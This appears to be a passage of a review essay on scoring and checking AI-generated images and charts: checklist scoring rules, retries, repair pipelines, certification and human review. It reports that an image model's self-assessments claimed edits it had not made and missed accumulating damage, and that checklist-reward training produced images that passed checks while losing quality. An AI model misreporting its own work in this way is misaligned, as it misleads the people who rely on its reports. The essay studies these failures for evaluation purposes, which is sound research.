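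*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) uses a standing list of seven common faults, including distorted anatomy, duplicated subjects and illegible text. A language model looks at each finished image and writes a check for every fault that could apply to it. These checks catch problems that the prompt's author didn't think to rule out. But the checklists for two image models then differ on the same prompt, which makes their all-pass rates harder to compare. Each added check also risks a false fail. At a false-fail rate of 2.5%, seven extra checks would make the judge reject 16% of the perfect images it would otherwise have accepted.

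## Scores between the average and all-or-nothing

Even if a judge answers every check correctly, a researcher still has to turn the answers into a score. Per-question accuracy gives partial credit to an image with faults, and the all-pass rate gives none. Several benchmarks use rules between these two, and the choice of rule can change which of two images or models ranks higher.

### Three charts under five rules

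Suppose a publisher orders a bar chart that will be graded on ten checks. Four are about the data (no bar is missing, and the heights, order and printed values are right). Three are about the text (title, subtitle and source line), and three are about decoration (an icon, the background colour and a border). In chart A, the icon is in the wrong corner. In chart B, one bar is too tall. Chart C has no errors in its data or text, but all three decorative details are wrong.

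| Rule | Chart A: icon misplaced | Chart B: one bar too tall | Chart C: three decorative faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| All-pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Geometric mean | 79% | 79% | 50% |
| Weighted average | 96% | 84% | 88% |
| Gate on critical requirements | pass | fail | pass |

The average is the share of checks that a chart passes, so A and B tie. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten results. If every result is one or zero, it gives the same verdict as the all-pass rule, because a single zero makes the product zero. The two rules differ only if the judge reports its confidence. The table assumes that the judge gives each met requirement a 100% chance of being met and each unmet one a 10% chance. A and B then score 0.1^(1/10), or 79%, and C scores 0.1^(3/10), or 50%.

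The weighted average counts each data check four times, each text check twice and each decoration check once, for a total of 25 points. A loses one point, B loses four and C loses three. The gate depends only on critical requirements, those whose failure alone makes the image unusable or misleading. Here the publisher has decided that the data and text are critical and the decoration is not.

C comes last on the average and the geometric mean, but it beats B on the weighted average and at the gate. Most publishers would probably prefer C, because chart B would give readers a false figure. Weights alone do not keep B out, since its 84% looks respectable. Good text and decoration can partly make up for a false bar in a weighted average, but not at a gate. Both rules also depend on someone's opinion of what matters. If the background should be a company's brand colour, C may be as useless as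 B.

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average with nearly 18,000 questions, between 2 and 20 per prompt, and averages the prompts' scores instead of pooling the questions. Liang and colleagues warn that an image can satisfy every question and still look unnatural or make no sense as a whole, and they use a second judge to deduct points for flaws in the entire image. The warning applies to all five rules in the table because they start from the same answers.

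### Splitting one requirement into fifteen checks

Splitting a requirement into several checks changes the average, as the example of the fifteen website circles showed, and can also change which of two charts scores higher. Suppose a bubble chart has fifteen bubbles, and nine checks cover other things. A checklist with a single check that all fifteen bubbles are right has ten checks in total, while one with a separate check for each bubble has 24.

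| What is wrong with the chart | Average, one check for all bubbles | Average, one check per bubble | All-pass verdict, either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bubble | 90% | 96% | fail |
| Five bubbles | 90% | 79% | fail |
| All fifteen bubbles | 90% | 38% | fail |
| The title and the legend | 80% | 92% | fail |

One wrong bubble lowers the score as much as fifteen do when the short list is used. With the long list, a chart with five wrong bubbles scores lower than the chart with a bad title and legend. Splitting the bubble check has raised the bubbles' share of the score from 10% to 63%, although nobody decided that bubbles matter more.

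Splitting the ten checks into 24 leaves the all-pass verdict the same only if the judge is perfect. At a false-fail rate of 2.5% per check, a perfect chart has a 78% chance of passing all ten checks but only a 54% chance of passing all 24. But separate questions may make the judge look at every bubble, which would reduce false passes.

Splitting the list into more checks also changes the geometric mean. If the judge assigns a 10% probability to the one wrong bubble being right and 100% to every other check, the score rises from 79% with ten checks to 91% with 24. Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root would give 10% with either list.

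Benchmarks vary widely in how finely they divide their requirements. *ProImage-Bench* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirements for 654 figures from textbooks and technical reports into 6,076 criteria and 44,131 yes/no checks, or about 67 checks per figure. *IGENBENCH* has about nine checks per infographic. The best image model on *ProImage-Bench* scores 0.791 on the checks but 0.553 on the criteria, so even within one benchmark the result depends heavily on which unit is scored.

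Changing the checklist affects rankings less than scores. When Ban and colleagues tried a second set of checklists, every score fell, but none of the eleven image models moved more than one place. An average is therefore a reasonable way to rank models on one checklist, but 80% on one list and 80% on another may mean quite different things.

### What the all-pass rate misses

Critics often say that the all-pass rate cannot separate weak models. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports strict and relaxed scores for 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks, ranging from molecules to sheet music. Under the strict rule, an image is correct only if it satisfies every point on its marking scheme and gets full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability. The relaxed score is a weighted average, with 70% for the marking scheme and 10% for each of the other three.

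Ten of the 19 model versions in Wang and colleagues' results have a strict score of 0.0%. The relaxed scores of those ten range from 6.7 to 21.2, so the highest is about three times the lowest. Someone who needs a correct diagram of a molecule can ignore this difference, because none of the ten can be relied on to produce one. Wang and colleagues defend the strict rule because one wrong atom or reversed arrow makes the whole image wrong. But a developer choosing which of the ten to improve needs the relaxed scores to tell them apart.

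All-or-nothing scores can also hide slow progress. If checks are independent and a model's accuracy on each rises from 50% to 70%, the share of images that pass all ten checks rises only from 0.1% to 3%. Later gains can then look sudden. On the history tasks in *GenExam*, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 had a relaxed score of 67.4 and a strict score of 2.4, while GPT-Image-1.5 had a relaxed score of 90.9 and a strict score of 51.2.

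Training is another reason to keep the average. Ban and colleagues trained image models with a method that draws several images from one prompt, scores them and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, every image in the group can score zero, and the model then learns nothing from that prompt. They therefore used the share of checks passed as the reward. In one of their tests, training on that reward alone raised the share by about 8%.

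Only separate scores for each type of check show which part of an image failed. An all-pass verdict or an overall average of 90% does not. Researchers can publish the separate scores alongside whichever headline score they prefer.

An average can hide a large difference in how often systems get a task entirely right. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests image systems on 730 tasks with 1,801 checks and reports both an all-pass rate and an average. On tasks that require remembering earlier parts of a conversation, FLUX.2-dev averages 52.9% and Google's Nano Banana 60.2%, but FLUX.2-dev gets only 11% of these tasks entirely right, while Nano Banana gets 48%.

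Nano Banana's failures must be concentrated in fewer tasks, possibly because long conversations sometimes exceeded its input limit and it produced no image. A missing image fails every check, which lowers the average a good deal but adds only one failed task.

### Soft-TIFA and its two means

Kamath and colleagues score *GenEval 2* automatically with Soft-TIFA, which asks a vision-language model one question for each element of the prompt. It records the probability that this judge assigns to the right answer, whereas the original TIFA records only whether the judge's answer is right. Soft-TIFA can combine these probabilities into either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

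If the probabilities for five elements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their arithmetic mean is 0.74 and their geometric mean is 0.58. If all five were 0.74, both means would be 0.74. The geometric mean is lower in the first case because the single low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. Kamath and colleagues therefore use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many elements are right, and the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole prompt is. With either mean, the benchmark score is the ordinary average over all images.

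| Image model | Elements right, according to people | Arithmetic mean | Whole prompts right, according to people | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 82.8 | 31.0% | 44.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 80.8 | 26.8% | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 67.1 | 15.3% | 21.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 69.7 | 14.3% | 22.8 |

The arithmetic mean is close to the human figure for these models. The geometric mean is too high for all eight models in the study, by 13.6 points in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It also widens Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image from 4 points to 11.

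Some of the excess may come from the judge's errors, but taking the root would cause an excess anyway, because it gives an image with one fault more credit as the prompt gets longer. Suppose an image gets one of a prompt's ten elements wrong, and the judge is certain that the other nine are right. People would score the image zero, but the geometric mean falls below 50% only if the judge gives the wrong element a probability of less than about 0.1%, since 0.5¹⁰ is roughly 0.001. With three elements, the threshold is 12.5%.

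The geometric mean ranks images slightly better than the arithmetic mean. If one image that people accepted and one that they rejected are picked at random, the accepted image has the higher geometric mean 94.5% of the time and the higher arithmetic mean 93.0% of the time. These percentages depend only on the order of the scores, not on their level. A publisher could therefore use the geometric mean to choose the most promising of several images, but shouldn't read 44.6 as the percentage that are fit to print.

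### Hard requirements, soft requirements and caps

To use a gate, someone must decide in advance which requirements are critical. In *MathVis*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for 512 tasks in which a language model writes code that draws a mathematical figure. One task is to illustrate Rouché's theorem, which gives conditions under which two functions have the same number of zeros inside a closed curve. The prompt specifies the functions f(z) = z³ and g(z) = z + 1 and a circle of radius 2.

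This task has five hard requirements. For example, the figure must specify the right circle and state that f and f + g each have three zeros inside it. Each hard requirement scores 0 or 1, and nothing else in the figure can make up for a 0. The four soft requirements concern clarity, such as whether labels overlap. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20.

"Soft" might suggest that these requirements are optional, but under the strict rule they are not:

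strict delivery = T × H × [S = 1]

T is 1 if the code runs and produces a figure, and H is 1 if the figure meets every hard requirement. The last factor is 1 only if the weighted soft score S is perfect. Suppose a figure meets every requirement except that its formula labels are slightly hard to read. If the labels have a weight of 0.25 and score 0.5, S is 0.875 and strict delivery is 0.

The strict rule therefore requires a figure to pass every requirement, and S only measures how close it came. T × H alone would require it to pass only the critical ones. The difference may be small in practice, since partial soft credit adds less than half a percentage point to the best model's result.

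Wei and colleagues fix the weights and the division into hard and soft before they run any model. Otherwise a researcher could see the results first and then classify a favoured model's errors as non-critical.

*Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark for models that recreate an image as code, uses a milder version of the gate. A rater scores four categories from 0 to 5, and the benchmark takes a weighted average. Under the strictest settings, a score of 1.5 or less in either of the two critical categories limits the total to 2.5. With equal weights, scores of 1, 5, 5 and 5 would average 4.0, but if the 1 is in a critical category, the image gets 2.5. Unlike with a pass-or-fail gate, a very poor image can still score lower than a poor one.

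### When one check depends on another

A single fault can fail several checks, so whoever designs the scoring rule has to decide how much that fault should lower the score. Suppose a chart has ten checks. One is for whether there is a legend, and three are for the legend's country names, colours and order. The legend is missing but everything else is right. A judge that sees each question separately might still answer "yes" on the country names, because they also appear beside the bars.

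Ban and colleagues' dependency-aware checklist prevents this by failing any question that depends on a failed one, so the chart scores 6 out of 10. Dropping the three dependent questions instead would give 6 out of 7, or 86%. That treats the missing legend as one fault, whereas failing the questions reflects how much information the reader has lost.

The links also magnify some of the judge's mistakes. If the chart does have a correct legend but the judge overlooks it, that one error lowers the average from 100% to 60%. In Ban and colleagues' checklists, the chains are up to five levels deep, and a single question can depend directly on up to ten others.

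### The same argument in medicine

Health researchers had much the same dispute twenty years ago. Diabetes care involves several steps, such as a yearly foot examination and the right drugs. Nolan and Berwick (2006) proposed all-or-none measurement, in which care counts as a success only if the patient received every step.

Van Matre (2006), in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*, objected to all-or-none scoring with an example of three patients. Patient A receives all five steps, patient B almost all and patient C none, yet B and C get the same score. In a reply under the same title, Nolan and Berwick conceded that their measure would not help to compare B and C. They had wanted to show the difference between A and B, and they argued that any such measure suits some purposes and not others.

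Another critic, Chelmowski, pointed out that a foot examination one week late would count the same as one several years late. Nolan and Berwick answered that this information is lost when someone turns a length of time into a yes or no, which can happen under any scoring rule. They recommended all-or-none scoring mainly for steps that are naturally yes-or-no, such as whether a doctor prescribed a drug. The spelling of a chart's title is also naturally yes-or-no, but a bar can be 2% too tall or twice as tall as it should be, so a check on bar heights needs a stated tolerance, whether the final score is an average or an all-pass rate.

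Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) compared the two approaches on records from 2,822 physicians and 63,869 patients, using ten measures of diabetes care. The physicians averaged 71% on a weighted average, but only 10% of their patients, on average, met all ten measures. (If the measures were independent and each had a 71% chance of success, the figure would be about 3%, so failures cluster among patients as they do among images.)

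The two scores mostly agreed on the best physicians but not on the worst. Of the physicians, 982 (35%) had an all-or-none score of zero, and 132 of those were in the top half on the weighted average. When the researchers repeatedly resampled each physician's patients, the all-or-none score had a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.91 for the weighted average.

Small samples probably explain much of this. Each physician had about 23 patients, and a physician with a true success rate of 5% would have a 31% chance of seeing no successes among 23. Similarly, a weak model can score zero on an image benchmark with a few dozen prompts even if its true success rate is above zero.

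### What a benchmark should report

Wang and colleagues urge other researchers to publish strict and relaxed scores side by side. If a paper also gives the mean number of checks per image and an average pooled over all checks, readers can calculate how many checks a failing image fails on average. A benchmark should also report how many images it used. If none of 1,000 images is correct, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but if none of 20 is correct, the rate could still be 14%.

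For infographics and diagrams, the most useful addition would be the share of images that meet every critical requirement, along with a list of those requirements, set before testing. This share can't be lower than the all-pass rate. If a model had an all-pass rate of 49% and met every critical requirement in 80% of images, most of its failing images would have only minor faults. If it met every critical requirement in only 52%, nearly all of its failing images would be misleading or unusable.

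The results should include pass rates for each type of check and the judge's error rates on whole images. Researchers could also release the individual answers, so that a publisher who cares about brand colours could weight the checks differently. For *IGENBENCH*, that would be 5,259 ones and zeros per model.

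## Retrying, checking and repairing images

Most of the rates above come from a single attempt at each prompt. A publisher whose chart comes out wrong can run the prompt again, ask for a correction or repair the chart. Running it again works if the first result was bad luck, but not if something about the prompt makes the model fail every time.

### Three attempts at the same task

Two measures describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@3, is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. It suits a publisher who can pick out the good attempt and discard the others. The second, pass^3, is the share on which all three succeed, which matters more for a service that sends out whatever it generates. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p:

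pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³

pass^3 = p³

Wei and colleagues report both for *MathVis*, in which language models write code that draws mathematical figures. Sixteen models attempted each of the 512 tasks three times, and an attempt counted only if the figure met every hard and soft requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra performed best.

| GPT-6-Astra | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
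| One attempt | 31.25% | |
| pass@3 | 38.28% | about 67% |
| pass^3 | 24.22% | about 3% |

GPT-6-Astra succeeded on 472 of its 1,536 attempts, three per task. That total and the two rates imply that 316 tasks had no successes, 44 had one, 28 had two and 124 had three, so all three attempts had the same outcome on 86% of tasks. After a failed attempt, another attempt at the same task succeeded only about 7% of the time. The other models show the same pattern, and none of the 16 gained more than about 7 percentage points from three attempts instead of one.

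Broken code explains few of GPT-6-Astra's failures, since 94% of its attempts produced a figure. Many of the 316 tasks may be too hard for it. But the prompts do not list the checks, so a model that omits a required label on one attempt will probably omit it on all three. A faulty check would also fail every attempt. If the models ran with little randomness, their three attempts would be nearly identical, which would make retrying look less useful than it could be.

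Image models that start from random noise may vary more from one attempt to the next, so these figures don't show how much retrying would help with them. A publisher can find out by generating several images from each of a few dozen typical prompts.

Retrying also requires a person or program to recognise when a figure is correct. Suppose a publisher allows up to three attempts and stops when a checker accepts a figure. The checker accepts every correct figure and has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong one. With GPT-6-Astra's results, the publisher would get the following outcomes.

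| Attempts allowed per task | Correct figures accepted | Wrong figures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 35 |
| 3 | 191 | 91 |

The extra attempts add 31 correct figures and 56 wrong ones. Most of these attempts are on tasks that the model never gets right, and each gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong figure.

### Feedback and self-checking

A second attempt may do better if the model receives feedback on what was wrong with the first. In Qwen-Image-Agent, a language model writes a checklist for the prompt and a vision-language model checks the image against it. The system adds the failed items to the prompt and tries again, up to three times. On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, this feedback raised the weighted average all-pass rate over four kinds of task from 42.1% to 45.4%. Web search made a much larger difference, as the rate fell to 34.3% without it.

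Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small gain. The image model already draws most of what the prompt describes, which leaves fewer errors for feedback to correct. The checklists are also generic, and the feedback comes only after the system has decided what to draw. If the system has to work out a historical event from a date and a place and picks the wrong one, the picture will probably pass a checklist based on the same mistake.

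Some image models also evaluate their own output. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which leads the original *IGENBENCH* results, returns a summary of its reasoning that usually ends with an assessment of the image. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) examined these summaries while feeding the model's images back to it for 100 rounds of editing. In one test, the model was told in every round to add an apple to a table. In three consecutive rounds of one run, the summaries reported seven apples before the edit and eight after it, but the picture still had seven. In the next round, the model added a whole row of apples.

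In another test, which used instructions to copy the picture exactly, noise built up and became obvious after about 5 to 10 rounds. The summaries first mentioned noise or similar damage much later, after an average of 20 rounds for one starting picture and 37 for another. Automatic quality scores were also unreliable. Of the 23 that Tang and colleagues tried, 21 rated some of the damaged pictures above cleaner versions.

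These summaries leave out most of the model's reasoning, and Tang and colleagues did not measure how often the model approves a failed edit. Their examples are still a good reason not to treat its approval as an independent check. They also show that repairing a picture through repeated edits is risky, because each edit can damage parts that were already right. Adding an instruction to remove the noise did not prevent the damage.

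### Building an infographic from separate parts

InfoAgent, which has the highest *IGENBENCH* scores, draws the parts of an infographic separately so that it can correct one part without redrawing the others. Li and colleagues describe a process with five main steps.

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plans every element of the infographic. The plan records each element's text or data, its source, its position, the elements it is linked to and the checks it must pass. The system leaves out any factual claim that has no source.

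2. The system chooses how to draw each element. Qwen-Image paints the background and illustrations, leaving clear areas for everything else. Code draws the exact text, numbers, charts and legends, as well as the arrows and labels that connect them to other elements.

3. The system combines these layers and keeps a record of which object on the page belongs to which element of the plan.

4. Checkers test each element and answer "pass", "fail" or "unknown". For anything drawn by code, a program can read the wording and position directly from the file. Checks on the painted parts, and on whether a source supports a claim, rely on a model's judgment.

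5. The system repairs critical elements that did not pass, starting with the smallest possible change. If changing one property of an element doesn't work, it tries the whole element, then a larger area and finally the whole page. After each change it re-checks the linked elements. It undoes the change if a critical check that used to pass no longer does, or if the change has broken anything outside the linked elements. There are at most three rounds.

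One example is an infographic about a film's box-office results. To fit the words "Over 1 billion yuan" inside a panel, the system reduced the type from 34 to 31 pixels. It then checked that the wording was unchanged, the type was still large enough, nothing overlapped and the figure was still linked to the right chart.

Li and colleagues tested several versions on all 600 *IGENBENCH* prompts.

| System | Per-question accuracy | All-pass rate |
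|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image with the original prompt | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image with InfoAgent's plan as the prompt | 50% | 5% |
| A language model drawing everything in code | 82% | 32% |
| InfoAgent without repair | 88% | 45% |
| InfoAgent with repair | 93% | 59% |

Most of the improvement comes before any repair. Qwen-Image gets 5% of infographics entirely right when given the plan as its prompt, and drawing the same kind of plan in layers raises that to 45%. Repair adds 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 18.

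Repair cuts the share of failed checks from 12% to 7%, a reduction of about 42%, but the number of failing infographics falls by only about 25%, from 330 to 246. Before repair, a failing infographic has about 1.9 failed checks on average, so correcting one fault often leaves another. InfoAgent also has no access to the benchmark's questions, so it can only look for faults its own checks cover.

### Repairing critical faults

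Li and colleagues also built a benchmark that starts from a request and a set of sources instead of a complete description. Its 200 test requests average 8.4 requirements each. One request is for an infographic about the connection between the gut and the brain, which must state that about 90% of the body's serotonin comes from the gut without implying that 90% of the brain's serotonin does. In the benchmark, a requirement is critical if getting it wrong could invalidate the main claim, an exact value, a source or an essential link between text and picture.

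InfoAgent meets every requirement in 28.5% of these infographics and every critical requirement in 61.5%. Without repair, the rates are 23.5% and 46.0%. Repair helps more with critical requirements because the system stops once all the critical checks pass, even if smaller faults remain. A third of the infographics meet every critical requirement but have some other fault.

InfoAgent's all-pass rate is only 11 percentage points higher than plain Qwen-Image's on this benchmark (28.5% against 17.5%), even though Qwen-Image did not receive the sources. On *IGENBENCH* the gap is 57 points, probably because the prompts there supply the data, so a system that copies text and plots numbers exactly can pass most of the checks. Here the system must also choose the right facts and qualify them correctly. In a smaller test on 80 requests, the all-pass rate fell from 30% to 20% when the sources conflicted,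 although the size of that drop is uncertain with so few requests.

Li and colleagues tested whether local repair works better than redrawing the whole infographic. The first three columns of results come from 120 infographics they examined in detail, and the last comes from all 200.

| Method | Detected critical faults fixed | Infographics with a new fault | Area changed | Every critical requirement met |
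|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | | | 46.0% |
| Redrawing everything | 74.8% | 10.0% | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Local repair, ignoring linked elements | 79.1% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 54.5% |
| Local repair, including linked elements | 85.9% | 3.3% | 12.4% | 61.5% |

Ignoring links produces the smallest edits but introduces new faults in more than twice as many infographics as the full method does. If a label moves, for example, its arrow may have to move too. Redrawing everything fixes the fewest faults and creates the most new ones.

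The checkers find 90.6% of critical faults and local repair fixes 85.9% of those, so together they remove about 78%. As with long checklists, the chance of getting everything right falls as the number of items grows. If each fault were found and fixed independently, an infographic with one critical fault would have a 78% chance of a complete repair, but one with three would have a 47% chance (0.778³).

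Checking and repair cost little compared with a designer's time. They raise the average cost of an infographic from about 10 to 17 US cents and the time to produce it from 38 to 72 seconds.

### How much a certificate can guarantee

InfoAgent ends by issuing a certificate that lists the result of every check. It marks the infographic as certified only if every critical check has passed, so an "unknown" on any of them prevents certification. Li and colleagues compared these decisions with a separate evaluation of all 200 infographics. They found that 92.2% of the certified infographics met all critical requirements (precision), and that InfoAgent certified 86.2% of the infographics that met them (recall).

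Of the 200 infographics, 61.5%, or 123, meet every critical requirement. The system certifies 86.2% of these, or 106. Those 106 make up 92.2% of all certified infographics, so the system certifies about 115 in total (106/0.922).

| | Meets every critical requirement | Fails at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 106 | 9 | 115 |
| Not certified | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 123 | 77 | 200 |

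A publisher who used all 200 infographics would publish 77 with a critical fault. Using only the certified ones would reduce that to 9, but would also exclude 17 good ones. About 8% of the certified infographics would still be misleading or unusable, though with a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 14%.

Smaller faults are much more common. Only 57 of the 200 infographics meet every requirement, so at least 58 of the 115 certified ones have some fault, even if it isn't critical.

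The 92.2% also depends on the share of infographics that are good. The system wrongly certifies 9 of the 77 bad ones, or about 12%. If a publisher's infographics were harder and only 40 out of 200 met every critical requirement, the same error rates would give about 34 correct certifications and 19 wrong ones. More than a third of the certified infographics would have a critical fault.

Even the 8% may be too low, because Li and colleagues used Gemini both for InfoAgent's model-based checks and for their main evaluation. The evaluation used separate instructions and had no access to InfoAgent's plan, but both could still miss the same flaws. The certificate also tests claims against the sources the system received, so an error in a source can pass every check.

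Certification works best for the parts drawn by code. In a sample of 600 checks, those that read the drawing file had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96 out of 100. Visual checks scored 83, excluding the 10% of cases they marked as "unknown". An ordinary image model produces only pixels, so every check on its output must be visual.

### Training with a checklist

Developers can train a model to make fewer errors instead of correcting its images afterwards. Ban and colleagues rewarded models for the share of checks that each image passed, which raised that share by about 8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 6.8% on FLUX.1-dev. Adding a second reward, based on which images people prefer, increased the gain on FLUX.1-dev to 10.5%.

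Passing a higher share of checks should also raise the all-pass rate, but possibly by very little. Suppose a model passes 70% of its checks and training raises this by a relative 8%, to 75.6%. For a prompt with 18 checks, about the average in Ban and colleagues' training data, the all-pass rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.7% if failures were independent. Real models would probably do somewhat better because their failures cluster, but most images would still have errors.

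The reward also gives no bonus for passing every check. Improving an image from five passed checks out of ten to six earns the same reward as improving one from nine to ten, although only the second change produces an image that passes every check. Training may therefore improve poor images without making many more of them fully correct.

Ban and colleagues' main results are shares of checks passed and comparisons between pairs of images, so they do not show how the all-pass rate changed. The results for a larger model, FLUX.2-dev, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) do not show this either. In that study, a vision-language model compared images from each trained version with images from the original on 1,000 prompts. A version no better or worse than the original would win 50% of the comparisons.

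| Reward used in training | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 36.6% |
| Human preferences | 50.7% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, plus a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% |

Training on the checklist alone made the images worse overall. Ban and colleagues found that the images lost detail and sometimes lacked the style or scenery that the prompt specified. Because the comparisons cover general quality as well as accuracy, a model could lose most of them and still pass more checks.

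Training with both the checklist and human preferences as rewards had a different side effect. When a prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. An extra object like this can make a judge more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture contains toys, even though the prompt rules it out. The penalty for unwanted additions addresses this, and Ban and colleagues apply it only to prompts that call for strict accuracy. When they applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail.

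The choice of training prompts can matter too. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the average share of checks passed, but changes the prompts as the model improves. In each round, the system tests the current model on 120 prompts. A language model looks for recurring failures, such as wrong counts or misspelt text, then writes new training prompts that target them. Zhang and colleagues report that this improves several image models and works better than a fixed set of handwritten prompts. Their summary score averages five benchmarks with different scoring rules, so it can't be read as an all-pass rate either.

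The VVRBench experiment with coloured shapes counted fully correct images, but it compared sets of training prompts, not rewards. To compare rewards for infographics, developers could train one model on the share of checks passed and another on the same reward plus a bonus for passing them all, then measure how often each model's images pass every check on new prompts (the all-pass rate). Calculating this rate during training would require no further judging, because the judge already evaluates every check.

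## When images can be used without human review

Training and repair reduce errors but do not remove them, so a publisher still has to decide whether a person should look at each image before it goes out. For infographics in business analytics and education, Tang and colleagues conclude that a person should. Their argument has three premises:

1. A single error can invalidate a whole infographic.
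2. Even the best model makes at least one error in about half of its infographics.
3. People easily overlook these errors.

Tang and colleagues measured the second premise, but they assert the first and cite earlier research for the third. They recommend that people check and correct the images, which also assumes that those people will find the errors. But reviewers may miss the same errors that readers easily overlook, so the third premise weakens this remedy even though it supports the warning.

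### When one error is enough

In January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and placed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of stronger gusts. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* for the Washington Post that these two places and several others on the map do not exist. The agency confirmed that the office had used AI to draw the base map.

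The wrong place names alone made the map useless, because people in Camas Prairie could not tell which part of the forecast applied to them. A map like this could still pass checks on its title, colours and legend.

When Li and colleagues tested InfoAgent on their own benchmark, nearly half of the failing infographics had only minor faults. The share for Nanobanana-Pro on *IGENBENCH* is unknown.

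How much of an image is critical depends on its use. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), which tests image models on illustrations for natural-science papers, argues that an error in any key element may distort a figure's meaning. The same is true of an exam diagram or a dosage chart, because someone will rely on almost everything it shows. A slide for an internal sales meeting needs the right figures and labels, but a misplaced icon is acceptable. If a picture only sets the mood for an article, or a designer is going to redraw it, an extra window on a building does no harm.

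The all-pass rate is the right measure for the exam diagram. For the sales slide, the publisher needs the share of images that meet every critical requirement. Neither rate matters much for the mood picture, which an editor can judge by looking at it.

People can also reuse an image for another purpose. If a manager copies a chart from the sales slide into the annual report, a missing source line that nobody minded in the meeting may become a serious omission.

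### How many images contain an error

The figure of one half comes from a single benchmark and a model that now has successors. Errors are already rare on simple pictures. GPT-Image-2 gets 98% of the easiest coloured-shape prompts in VVRBench entirely right. But InfoAgent, the best system on *IGENBENCH*, still fails on 41% of the infographics.

Language models that draw by writing code have similar trouble with difficult figures. On the mathematical tasks of Wei and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra had the highest all-pass rate at 31%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23%.

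*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* tests GPT-Image-2 on scientific illustrations, which are harder to generate. Its benchmark uses 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. Experts with PhDs wrote a prompt for each, and a vision-language model compared the generated image with a list of the elements in the original. For elements that the prompt specified, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.89 out of 1 on layout, 0.81 on objects, 0.57 on relations such as arrows, and 0.39 on text. About half of the text elements in its images had no basis in the prompt or the original figure.

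The text score gives a label credit only if its wording matches exactly, so even a harmless paraphrase scores zero. These scores are also averages, so they don't show how many figures were entirely right. But a scientific illustration usually has many labels, and if accuracy per label is anywhere near 39%, very few figures would have every label correct.

The second premise therefore still holds for images full of text and data, but not for pictures with few requirements. Even at a 98% success rate, 20 of every thousand such pictures fail.

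### How well people notice errors

Sharp, polished images can be badly wrong. *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* compared pictures from six image generators with a control set. Four of the six matched the controls on detail and clarity, with average scores of 1.99 or 2.00. On anatomical accuracy, the best generator, DALL-E, averaged 0.80, and all six scored significantly below the controls. A patient could not tell from the quality of these pictures that the anatomy was wrong.

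Experts who look for errors do find them. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 evaluations of AI-generated medical images. In the largest rating exercise, 33 health professionals each rated 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts generated by DALL-E 3, a 2023 model. They judged 80.8% anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for teaching.

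In another of these studies, ophthalmologists rated generated pictures of the eye, and the senior ones were more critical. None of these results measures the share of faults that a busy editor would catch, because the raters knew they were assessing AI images and studies of this kind count only the faults that raters report.

People without training seldom check the images they generate. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no data visualization experience to make charts with ChatGPT. Each person had three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best, and no time limit. ChatGPT drew the charts with code, so they didn't have the garbled pixels of an image model. Three researchers with design experience then examined all 178 charts.

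The researchers found an average of 1.89 design flaws per chart, most often missing units, unsuitable labels and axes that did not start at zero. They rated 42 charts as unusable or barely usable, and ChatGPT did not flag any of them. But the participants rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions. Several trusted charts because they looked tidy. One described a set of charts that averaged 2.4 flaws each as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand".

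Lee and colleagues did not count how many of the flaws participants noticed, and a professional reviewer would presumably notice more. Their study is stronger evidence about readers, and about employees who make a chart for a meeting and send it straight out, than about professional reviewers.

The wind map shows that an error can also get past an official body. The office posted the map on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, theSame day the Washington Post asked about it. Mellen also found a forecast from the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, dated 25 November, with misspelt place names and the logo of Google's Gemini. The agency did not confirm that AI had made that one. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that staff who aren't trained to check place names and logos won't realize they are making a mistake.

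### How many errors a reviewer catches

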